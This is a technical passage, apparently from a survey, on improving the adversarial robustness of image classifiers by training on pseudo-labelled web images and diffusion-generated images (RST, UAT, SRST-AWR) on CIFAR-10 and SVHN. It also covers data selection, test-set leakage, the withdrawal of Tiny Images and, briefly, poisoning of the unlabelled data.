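Carmon and colleagues used SVHN to measure how much is lost by training on pseudo-labels instead of true labels. They could not measure this on CIFAR-10 because the extra pictures have no true labels. SVHN has a core training set of about 73,000 digits and an extra set of about 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. They trained one network on the core set, one on both sets with true labels, and one on both sets with pseudo-labels replacing the true labels on the extra set. They used an attack size of 4/255 because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results.

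| Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled, 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

True labels gave a gain of 11.1 points, and pseudo-labels gave 10.7, or about 96% as much. The accuracy gap shrank from 19.4 points to 11.1, and standard accuracy had little room to rise. This result fits much better than the CIFAR-10 result with the account that unlabelled data mainly help with stability.

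Two features of the design favoured the extra data. The labelling network was wrong on only 1.6% of the extra digits, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of poor labels. All three networks had the same number of updates, so the first made about 170 passes through the core set, while the other two made about 21 through the full set. Some of the 10.7 points may therefore come from overfitting in the baseline, though this would not affect the comparison between pseudo-labels and true labels.

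All of these figures are upper bounds. Carmon and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to measure a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of limited size. The smoothed classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain $\ell_2$ length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can alter the answer. The margin is estimated from 10,000 noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. For training, they replaced the attack in the KL term of TRADES with random noise.

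On CIFAR-10, self-training raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. The self-trained network was trained for eight times as many updates, but training the baseline for longer did not improve it. Moving all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\tfrac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx0.435$, so the certificate also covers every $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 2/255. This is a quarter of the usual size, so the 63.8% is not comparable with the 62.5% above. On SVHN at the same radius, certified accuracy was 65.0% with the core set, 69.7% with pseudo-labels and 70.0% with true labels. Because these certificates do not rely on PGD, the gain from unlabelled pictures is not only due to PGD failing to find the right perturbation.

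To see how many labels the method needs, Carmon and colleagues kept between 2,000 and 32,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, trained the labelling network on those alone, and moved the remaining CIFAR-10 images into the unlabelled set. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy was about level with that of the best network trained on all 50,000. (They describe it as higher in the main text and comparable in the appendix.) With 2,000 labels it was only two points lower. But the classifier that selected the 500,000 extra images had been trained on all 50,000 labels, so the experiment measures how good the pseudo-labels have to be, not how many labels the whole procedure needs.

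### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues developed a closely related family of methods at the same time, under the name unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). Its members differ in what they ask of the network on an unlabelled picture $x$. With online targets (UAT-OT), the target is the network's own current prediction:

$$L_{\text{OT}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

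Here $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as constant, so the update can move the prediction on the attacked picture but not the target. With fixed targets (UAT-FT), an ordinary network trained on the labelled pictures supplies a pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$, as in RST:

$$L_{\text{FT}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, \hat y(x)\big).$$

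UAT++ adds the two, with a weight of 5 on the first, and uses the same attacked picture for both to save computation.

RST computes the cross-entropy on the unmodified picture, while UAT-FT computes it on the attacked one. Suppose a network with two classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture with the pseudo-label "cat", and an attack lowers this to 0.4. The cross-entropy is 0.11 in RST and 0.92 in UAT-FT. The KL term is 0.55 in both RST and UAT++. With the weights each group used, the total loss is 3.4 for RST and 3.7 for UAT++, most of it from the KL term in both cases. UAT-FT has no KL term, so it trains the network to be stable under attack only through the cross-entropy with the pseudo-label.

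The main UAT experiments removed labels from existing datasets. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels and used 32,000 other training images without labels. On SVHN, they kept 1,000 labels and used 60,000 unlabelled digits, with a smaller attack size of 0.01 (about 2.5/255). The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack for UAT++, which did better than either of its parts alone.

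| | Few labels only | Few labels, UAT++ | All labels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

The last column is the rise from the first figure to the second, divided by the rise from the first to the third. Uesato and colleagues claim to capture over 95% of the improvement, and elsewhere 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN. Their printed accuracies do not give those shares by this calculation, but dividing the accuracies themselves almost exactly reproduces the last two (54.1/55.5 is 97.5% and 84.4/86.2 is 97.9%). That ratio is a poor measure of captured improvement, since the CIFAR-10 network with no unlabelled pictures would already score 59% on it.

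A share of 91 to 94% is still a strong result, and it supports the idea that inputs matter more than labels. The share was lower, at 83%, in a short run on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_2$ attacks of length 0.435, where robust accuracy was 47.3% with few labels, 66.3% with UAT and 70.3% with all labels. Using fewer labels in the main $\ell_\infty$ experiment also reduced robust accuracy, from 54.1% to 51.9% at 2,000 labels and 47.7% at 1,000. The unlabelled pictures in these tests came from datasets that people had already sorted into the right classes, so they were better training material than most collections of unlabelled pictures.

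### Fixed labels and current predictions

The simplest way to use unlabelled images is to add them to the KL term, which needs no labels, and skip the pseudo-labels. This is called consistency training, and UAT-OT is one version of it. Carmon and colleagues tried another version with their 500,000 images and got 56.5% robust accuracy, barely more than TRADES without extra data and six percentage points less than RST.

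Two things may explain why pseudo-labels work better than consistency training. The pseudo-labels are accurate, so they give the network the right answer directly. Consistency training uses the robust network's own predictions as targets, and a robust network never becomes accurate enough on unmodified images for its predictions to be good targets.

The standard accuracies support this. Consistency training reached 83.2%, compared with 89.7% for RST. Under attack, accuracy fell by similar amounts, 26.7 points for consistency training and 27.2 for RST. RST does better because it classifies more unperturbed pictures correctly. Consistency training can do little to improve that, because if the network mistakes a deer for a horse, the KL term only trains it to keep predicting "horse" under attack.

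The UAT experiments show the same difference between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, UAT-OT reached about 45% robust accuracy with the full set of unlabelled pictures, and fixed targets did significantly better. On SVHN, where UAT-OT reached about 83%, the two were about equal. Digits are easy to classify even with few labels, so the network mainly has to learn to keep its predictions stable, and those predictions are good enough targets. On CIFAR-10 it also has to learn to classify the pictures.

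Another weakness of consistency training is that a network can be perfectly stable by giving every class the same probability. Uesato and colleagues found that without fixed pseudo-labels or a constant copy of the weights, their network learned to do this on the unlabelled pictures, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Carmon and colleagues let the update change the target too and saw no such collapse. They tried to guard against it by penalising uncertain predictions on the unlabelled pictures, but this lowered robust accuracy. On a smaller network (WRN-40-2), robust accuracy was 53.6% with no penalty, 52.9% with a weight of 0.1 and 43.4% with a weight of 0.6. The same network trained without unlabelled pictures reached 52.1%.

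The KL term is still useful alongside the pseudo-labels, since UAT++ outperforms UAT-FT. It also lowers accuracy under attack on the training set, which stayed below 80% with the KL term but reached nearly 100% by the end of training with fixed targets alone. UAT++ therefore has a much smaller robust generalisation gap than UAT-FT, mostly because it does worse on the training images and only slightly because it does better on the test images.

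### How many pseudo-labels can be wrong

Uesato and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong labels. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and reserved one half for training the labelling networks. In the other half, 4,000 images kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels. They varied the labelling network's error rate from 48% to 7% by training it on between 500 and 20,000 images. In a second series of experiments, they replaced true labels with wrong ones at random.

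When the label errors were random, robust accuracy hardly changed between 1% and 20% wrong labels, and it fell by less than ten points when half were wrong. At the highest noise level, it was 8.0 points above the best method that used no unlabelled images. Errors made by a real labelling network reduced robust accuracy more. It was roughly flat between 7% and 23% wrong labels, and at 48% it was 6.3 points above the labels-only baselines.

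Random errors do less harm partly because there are ten classes. When half the labels are wrong at random, the correct class still gets half of them and each wrong class gets less than 6%, so the correct label remains the most common. With only two classes, as in the Gaussian model, labels with the same error rate would carry no information about the class. A labelling network's mistakes are systematic and do not cancel. In ordinary training on such labels, each additional percentage point of label error lowered standard accuracy by 0.78 percentage points.

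Robust accuracy fell more slowly than that. Uesato and colleagues explain that the network still learns stability from a wrong label. To fit the label "dog" on a picture of a cat, it has to predict "dog" everywhere in the perturbation ball, so it learns the wrong class but also learns to keep its prediction the same when the picture changes slightly.

This tolerance of wrong labels has limits. The 6.3-point lead is over networks trained on 4,000 labels, which withstand attack on only about a third of the test pictures. Adding pictures with half-wrong labels is therefore better than adding none, but far worse than adding pictures with good labels. A network that copied a labeller with a 48% error rate would be right on about half of unmodified pictures, and its robust accuracy could not be any higher. When labels are scarce, the obvious way to improve robustness further is to use better pseudo-labels.

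### Better teachers for few labels

In RST and UAT, the labelling network (often called the teacher) learns only from the labelled pictures, but ordinary semi-supervised learning can use the unlabelled pictures at this stage too. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) trained their teacher with FixMatch, which takes a network's confident prediction on a lightly altered picture as the label for a heavily altered copy of it. Their robust training method, SRST-AWR, also makes two other changes.

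A soft pseudo-label keeps the teacher's probabilities instead of reducing them to a single class. If the teacher gives a picture 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the hard pseudo-label is "cat", which is entirely wrong if the picture shows a dog, while the soft label still gives "dog" a probability of 0.4.

It also gives each unlabelled picture its own weight in the KL term. With $t(x)$ for the teacher's class probabilities and $f(x)$ for those of the network in training, the weight is

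$$w(x) = \tfrac12\big[\,t(x)\cdot f(x) + 1 - t(x)\cdot f(x')\,\big],$$

where the dot product is close to 1 when both are confident of the same class and close to 0 when they are confident of different ones. If the network agrees with the teacher on the original picture and disagrees under attack, the weight is near 1. If it agrees in both cases, or in neither, the weight is near one half.

Unlike the stability term, the boundary error cannot be measured without labels. Yang and colleagues use the teacher's pseudo-labels instead, so that training concentrates on the images most likely to count towards the boundary error.

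They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-5, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training | Labels | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST, teacher trained on labels only | 4,000 | 79.8% | 46.7% |
| RST, FixMatch teacher | 4,000 | 83.4% | 49.3% |
| SRST-AWR, hard pseudo-labels | 4,000 | 84.4% | 50.0% |
| SRST-AWR, soft pseudo-labels | 4,000 | 84.6% | 51.7% |
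| TRADES | 50,000 | 83.9% | 51.7% |

With 8% of the labels, the full method matches TRADES trained with all of them. About half of its five-point lead over the original RST comes from the better teacher, and soft labels account for most of the rest. The weights seem to matter more when labels are very scarce. With 500 labels, or 50 per class, SRST-AWR reached 50.8%, compared with 43.9% when every picture had the same weight. These figures may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues say in one place that they chose the checkpoint by test-set accuracy and in another that they used a validation set. Rice and colleagues found that this choice made little difference in their own experiments.

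The teacher has the largest effect when the labels alone are not enough to train a decent teacher. With 1,000 labels from STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, RST reached 60.8% standard accuracy and 34.0% robust accuracy, while SRST-AWR reached 89.6% and 70.0%.

Few-label methods can also seem more robust than they are when tested against a weaker attack. ARMOURED, which trains an ensemble and selects pseudo-labels by agreement among its networks, had reported 55.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack, ahead of the 52.4% that SRST-AWR reached with the same network design. Under AutoAttack, ARMOURED dropped to 35.2% and SRST-AWR to 47.4%.

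Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, changed the attack used in training rather than the labels. A full-strength attack may push a picture far beyond the decision boundary. If the network gives an attacked cat 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", the wrong class leads by 0.85. Their method moves the attacked picture back along a straight line towards the original until the lead falls to a set threshold. It finds this point by repeated halving, which takes a few forward passes and no further attack. For unlabelled pictures, the method replaces the true class's score with an average of the class scores, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The training loss uses both the weakened and the full-strength versions. During training, the attack size rises steadily to 10/255 at epoch 70 and then returns to 8/255.

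On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the two changes together raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 51.2% for RST and from 51.7% to 52.0% for SRST-AWR. Either change alone added about 0.2 points to RST, which is no more than the variation between runs. Ye and colleagues got 50.7% from unmodified RST, whereas Yang and colleagues got 49.3% with the same network design, number of labels and kind of teacher. Since two groups' versions of one method differ by 1.4 points, it is hard to be confident that the new idea caused an improvement of half a point.

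The largest reported gain, on SVHN, has a similar problem. Ye and colleagues report a rise from 45.0% to 53.2% when they add their method to SRST-AWR. But their SRST-AWR runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and Yang and colleagues had reported 50.8% for SRST-AWR. The gain over that figure is 2.4 points.

The two papers together also help to settle whether the RST or the UAT++ loss is better. The original experiments left this open because they differed in too many other ways. Yang and colleagues used teachers trained only on the labelled data and found that the two losses did equally well on CIFAR-10, while UAT++ was ahead by four to six points on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Ye and colleagues gave both methods a FixMatch teacher and found RST ahead on all three datasets they tried, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 3.7 on SVHN and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. Which loss is better seems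 to depend on the quality of the pseudo-labels, and with a good teacher RST is the better choice.

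## Choosing the unlabelled images

SVHN comes with an extra set of images, but CIFAR-10 does not, so RST and UAT both use extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators entered about 75,000 words into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 pixels square. Most of the 79.3 million images show nothing from CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the useful ones have to be found before the teacher labels them.

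### Two filters for one collection

Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to do the selecting:

1. They built a training set with eleven classes. Ten were the CIFAR-10 classes, with their 50,000 labelled pictures. The eleventh, "none of these", held a million random Tiny Images whose search keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10.
2. They trained a WRN-28-10 on this set, drawing half of each batch from each source. The checkpoint they kept could tell CIFAR-10 pictures from other Tiny Images 93.8% of the time.
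3. They discarded every Tiny Image that lay too close to a CIFAR-10 test picture. The limit was an $\ell_2$ distance of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, which is a typical difference of about 36 levels per colour value. This left 65.8 million pictures.
4. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it with the highest confidence.

The resulting 500,000 pictures are balanced by predicted class, but many of those classified as frogs or deer show neither animal. Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90 to 95% of the set is relevant. They chose not to tune the filter further, partly because real-world collections also contain irrelevant pictures.

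Uesato and colleagues first kept only pictures found by searching for the name of a CIFAR-10 class or one of its subtypes, such as a breed of dog, which left about two million. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier then gave each picture a probability for its keyword's class. They dropped pictures below 0.5 and took the highest-scoring 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class. This classifier had no "none of these" class and had to divide its probability among the ten classes even for a picture of a teapot, so the keyword filter removed most of the irrelevant pictures.

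Nobody labelled the selected pictures by hand, but both filters used human labels. Each used a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and the keywords are weak labels. Carmon and colleagues write that they did not use keywords, although keywords decided which pictures could serve as examples of "none of these".

Tiny Images was also an unusually good source of unlabelled images for CIFAR-10. The people who picked CIFAR-10 out of it rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one instance of the object, but the pictures left in Tiny Images come from the same search engines and have the same size. A hospital that labels some of its own scans has a similar pool of unlabelled ones, but someone who downloads a finished dataset usually does not.

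The filter used all the labels, which also weakens the RST results with few labels. Carmon and colleagues argue that a slightly worse filter would have changed little, because their networks tolerated a fair proportion of irrelevant images. This is plausible at 8,000 labels, but less so at a few hundred, where the filter might be much worse.

### Quantity and relevance

Carmon and colleagues trained on random subsets of their 500,000 unlabelled images. Using 100,000 images gave about half the gain of the full set. With 40,000, the network did worse than the published TRADES network, which they attributed to training settings unsuited to so few extra images. They concluded only that the benefit seemed to level off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget. Tiny Images could not have supplied many more relevant images.

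One experiment tested relevance by replacing part of the set with random Tiny Images, keeping the total at 500,000 and using a smaller network. Robust accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of relevant images. At 80% it was close to that of the full set, and at 50% it was still noticeably above the 52.1% baseline. Entirely random images made almost no difference. By the $1/\alpha^2$ rule from the Gaussian model, 500,000 half-relevant images are equivalent to 125,000 relevant ones, which should give a little over half the full gain. Training with random noise in place of attacks was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and certified accuracy fell below the baseline when 20% or less of the set was relevant.

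Uesato and colleagues found that a larger set of unlabelled images can make results worse. The table compares their results for UAT++, using a WRN-34-8 and all the CIFAR-10 labels, with those for the published TRADES network, which is slightly wider. Their strongest attack, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search towards each wrong class.

| Extra pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust, 20-step attack | Robust, MultiTargeted |
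|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

With 200,000 images, UAT++ leads TRADES by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. A much deeper network, the WRN-106-8, raises accuracy under MultiTargeted to 56.30%. The paper reports no network of that depth trained without extra images, so the WRN-106-8's 3.7-point lead over TRADES combines the effects of depth and data.

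They also repeated their 4,000-label experiment with web images from the filtered set of 200,000 in place of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower, at 48.6%, but the web images still gave about three quarters of the gain that the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images had given over training on the labelled images alone.

### Why the results at 500,000 differ

Under a 20-step attack, RST reached 63.1% accuracy with its 500,000 images. UAT++ came within one percentage point of that with 200,000 images but was five points behind with 500,000. Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to their largest set containing many more images that did not resemble CIFAR-10.

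Their method of selection makes this likely. Of the two million pictures that passed the keyword filter, about a million showed dogs and 50,000 showed deer or frogs. Some classes had fewer than 50,000 pictures with a probability above 0.5, so they kept all of these, even marginal ones, and repeated some at random to fill the quota. Carmon and colleagues could search the whole collection for each class, but they also ended up with poor pictures of frogs and deer.

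Wrong pseudo-labels are a less likely cause. Every picture that passed the UAT filter had a probability above 0.5 for its keyword's class, so the classifier's prediction matched the keyword. Such a picture, a drawing of a frog for example, can still be unlike the images in CIFAR-10.

Network size may also have mattered. A WRN-34-8 has about a fifth fewer weights than the WRN-28-10 used for RST. Uesato and colleagues found that their networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images when the training sets were larger, and that deeper networks did better on the set of 200,000. They report no results for deeper networks on the set of 500,000, so a lack of capacity could explain part of the drop.

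Some other differences in training can be ruled out as the main cause. UAT used 512 labelled and 4,096 unlabelled images per update but gave each unlabelled image an eighth of the weight of a labelled one, so the two sets counted equally, as they did in RST. UAT also trained for longer, going through the 500,000 images about 180 times by the second cut in the learning rate, compared with about 10 times in the whole RST run. The choice of loss is also an unlikely cause, because Yang and colleagues found that the losses tied on CIFAR-10 with this kind of teacher.

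The images and the network size are therefore the most likely explanations, but these experiments cannot separate their effects. Training each method on the other group's images would separate them.

### Pictures from other sources

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, used a source unconnected with CIFAR-10. They searched Bing for words related to the ten classes and collected 500,000 pictures within hours. A CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions matched the search words for 68% of them. With the RST procedure and a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES and 62.5% for the filtered Tiny Images, so the Bing pictures gave about half the gain that Tiny Images did.

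They also worked out how far the unlabelled data can be from the labelled data, using a generalisation of the Gaussian model. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the centres of the two classes in the labelled data, and $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$ the centres in the unlabelled data. The measure of difference is

$$d_\nu=\max_{k=1,2}\frac{\|\tilde\mu_k-\mu_k\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}.$$

If the unlabelled centres are 10 units apart and each has moved by 2, then $d_\nu=0.2$. When $d_\nu$ is below a constant no larger than 1/4, self-training reaches 1% robust error with about as many unlabelled inputs as before, up to a logarithmic factor. When $d_\nu$ is 1/2 or more, the robust error is at least 49% in some cases. For example, the two unlabelled clouds might differ along a direction unrelated to the labelled classes, and the learner would then align its weights with that direction.

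Distant data can also help when the same $m$ coordinates separate the classes in both sets. The learner can use the unlabelled inputs to find those coordinates, then train on the labelled examples using only those coordinates. The number of labels required then grows with $\sqrt m$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

Deng and colleagues proved that, in one special case, shifted data can do at least as well as data from the original distribution. Their experiments on photographs show no such advantage. As they added more noise to the 531,000 extra SVHN digits, the digits still helped, but less.

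### Picking the most useful pictures

Both Tiny Images filters keep the pictures on which a classifier is most confident. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, favour pictures on which it is unsure. An attack rarely changes the classification of a picture far from the decision boundary, so training on such pictures does little to make the network robust. Their best selection method groups the pictures by the network's internal features and favours those in the most uncertain region. It also keeps some other pictures to stop the network overfitting to the boundary.

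Reported robust accuracy was nearly the same with five to ten times fewer extra images, and the total running time was three to four times shorter. On SVHN, a tenth of the extra images was enough. The aim was to match the full set's accuracy with less computation, not to exceed it.

The two rules suit different stages of selection. In a raw web collection, most images that a classifier is unsure about are irrelevant, so choosing them would fill the training set with irrelevant data. Once a filter has removed those, an uncertain image is more likely to be a hard example of the right class. However, uncertain images are also more likely than confidently classified ones to have wrong pseudo-labels, which limits how much the training set can rely on them.

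### Leaks, imbalance and contamination

A web collection may contain copies of the test pictures. The teacher usually labels these copies correctly, so the network learns to be stable around the same pictures it will be tested on. In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies. When they removed near-copies too, robust accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 2 points in all their experiments. An effect of that size could have produced the whole 0.8-point lead over TRADES under their strongest attack.

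Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a near-copy. Uesato and colleagues compared GIST descriptors, which summarise the layout of an image, and removed about a million images. The pixel-distance rule used for RST removed 13.5 million, probably because many plain or blurry images are close to each other at this resolution. The rule can still miss a mirrored copy, whose pixels may all differ from the original's.

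Carmon and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 test images to choose the checkpoint of their selection classifier. This could affect only which Tiny Images counted as relevant, so any advantage was probably very small, but using held-out training images would have avoided it.

Imbalance between classes is harder to fix. Without a quota per class, about half of the pictures that passed the UAT keyword filter would have been of dogs. A quota prevents this but fills the rare classes with doubtful or repeated pictures. A smaller quota avoids both problems but discards good pictures of the common classes.

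Someone may also plant pictures in the unlabelled set. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures (500 in a set of 500,000) can make the trained network misclassify a chosen test picture. The more accurate training methods were easier to attack. Checking every picture by hand would prevent the attack but would take about as much work as labelling them. Carlini also proposed two defences that partly reduce the danger by finding and removing planted pictures.

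He tested seven methods in which the network labels the pictures as it trains, and RST was not among them. The original RST is probably less exposed to this attack, because its teacher learns only from labelled pictures. But FixMatch was one of the seven, so the better teachers that help when labels are scarce may also introduce this weakness.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Tiny Images' creators at MIT withdrew the collection in June 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its keywords, along with offensive pictures. The creators said the collection was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to check it reliably by eye. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

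As a result, researchers would have to go against that request to repeat the selection from the original source, test a different filter on the full collection, or find out whether better pictures of frogs and deer would have improved the UAT result at 500,000. Both groups had published their selected pictures, so others could retrain the networks on them, but those also come from the withdrawn collection. Ghosh and colleagues still describe the 500,000 pictures as one of the two usual sources of extra data for CIFAR-10, the other being generated images. A replacement set may give different results even with the same training method, as the Bing pictures did.

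### Checking a new collection

Adding unlabelled data can fail to improve performance or even reduce it markedly, as *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) notes of semi-supervised learning in general. The images are therefore worth checking by eye before training, by drawing 200 at random from each predicted class and counting how many belong to it. If the true share is 90%, a sample of this size will usually come within about four points of it, and it will show whether one or two classes are much worse than the rest. The classifier's confidence can't replace this check, because it can become unreliable when the unlabelled images come from a different distribution, as *C-Score* (2026) points out.

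Near-copies of validation and test images should be removed before selection starts. Checking the closest remaining pairs will show whether the similarity threshold was strict enough. It also helps to count the distinct images in each class, since repeats can hide a shortage, and to record where the images came from and who could have added to the collection.

The next step is to train with several amounts of extra data, including none, using the same network and early stopping each time. The number of updates may need adjusting for each amount. If robust accuracy falls as the set grows, measuring it on the training images helps to find the reason. If it is low there too, a larger network is worth trying before concluding that the extra images are the problem.

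A further run should replace the selected images with the same number of random ones from the same source. Random images gave RST almost no gain, so if they help nearly as much here as the selected ones did, the improvement probably comes from some other change in training.

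## Generated images in place of collected ones

Since Tiny Images was withdrawn, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks have been trained with extra pictures from a generative model, a network that produces new pictures resembling those in its training set. Researchers train this model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, generate a million or more new ones, and train the classifier on the generated and original pictures together. Because no pictures come from outside, the extra data cannot include web copies of test pictures, and nobody can plant poisoned ones. Why the method works is less obvious, since the generator learns only from pictures that the classifier could learn from directly.

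### Fitting, sampling and mixing

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, kept the structure of robust self-training and replaced the collected pictures:

1. Fit a generative model to the training pictures, and train an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with their labels.
2. Draw samples from the generative model and record the class that the classifier predicts for each.
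3. Keep the same number of samples for every class, in some versions only those with the highest confidence.
4. Train a new network robustly on batches that mix real and generated pictures in a fixed ratio.

The loss has the same form as in robust self-training, and the mixing ratio sets the balance between real and generated pictures. At 30% real pictures, a batch of 1,000 contains 300 real and 700 generated.

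The best generator tested was a diffusion model called DDPM. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. On CIFAR-10, DDPM learned from the pictures without their labels. The ordinary classifier, which was 95.7% accurate, then labelled the generated pictures.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a class-conditional version of EDM, a newer diffusion model. This version learns from labelled pictures and generates pictures of a requested class, which serves as their label. Its samples are therefore not strictly unlabelled data. When Wang and colleagues fitted EDM without labels and used pseudo-labels, robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 63.4% for the class-conditional version. Even the versions with an unlabelled generator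 used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels to train the classifier, so generated pictures replaced collected ones in these experiments without reducing the number of labels.

The filtering also varies. Gowal and colleagues sampled from DDPM until they had 100,000 images per class. For two weaker generators, they drew five million samples and kept the fifth that were classified most confidently. Wang and colleagues filtered their set of one million the same way but left larger sets unfiltered.

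### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows results for a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. An epoch here means 50,000 draws from the real and generated images combined, and robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack or a similar combination of attacks.

| Generated pictures | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 86.9% | 63.6% |
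| 1 million, DDPM, plus augmentation | 800 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 1 million, class-conditional EDM | 400 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| 50 million, class-conditional EDM | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The third row comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021). They also altered the training pictures with methods such as CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. They belong to the same DeepMind team as Gowal and colleagues, and both papers report the 63.6% result, so it counts once. Sehwag and colleagues also used diffusion images and reached 60.6% with a smaller network, WRN-34-10, according to Wang and colleagues.

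A WRN-70-16 had reached 65.9% with 500,000 pictures from the withdrawn Tiny Images collection. A hundred million DDPM samples therefore did about as well, and EDM samples did clearly better. The two EDM rows differ in training time as well as number of pictures, so the five-point gap between them is not all due to more data.

As generators have improved, researchers have used a smaller share of real images in each training batch. The best share was 80% for the crudest generator that Gowal and colleagues tried. Wang and colleagues used 30% with a million EDM samples and 20% with more. On average, their 2,000-epoch run at 20% used each real image about 400 times and each of the 50 million generated images less than twice.

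Generated images also helped on other datasets. On SVHN, a WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million EDM samples reached 64.0% robust accuracy, compared with 56.8% for a network that Gowal and colleagues trained without generated images. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy for a WRN-70-16 rose from 30.0% to 42.7%.

### Can a generator add information?

A sample from the generator depends only on the training pictures and on random numbers, so it contains no information about real pictures that was not already in the training set or built into the generator's design. Training the classifier on such samples therefore seems to offer no benefit.

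In the Gaussian example, the objection holds completely. Fitting a generator to the 100 labelled inputs would give two clouds centred on $\hat\theta$ and $-\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ is the average of those inputs. Averaging many samples from these clouds gives $\hat\theta$ again, so the robust error stays above 99.99%. The robust error fell to 0.05% with 16,000 real unlabelled inputs.

Averaging already makes full use of the labelled inputs in that example, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses its labelled images far less efficiently. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on only the real images, its final robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training set than on the test set. The network had largely memorised the training images. They then added different numbers of EDM samples without changing the number of updates.

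| Generated pictures | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Increasing the number of generated images from 50,000 to 500,000 raised the best robust accuracy by another seven points and eliminated robust overfitting, even though the generator contains the same information in both cases. A larger set is harder to memorise, so the network has to learn more of what the images have in common.

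The results level off in the last rows partly because of the experiment's design. With 30% real pictures, each run drew only about 14 million generated ones, so it could not have used all of a 50-million set. With 20 million generated pictures and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated pictures, doubling the training time slightly lowered robust accuracy, even at the best checkpoint.

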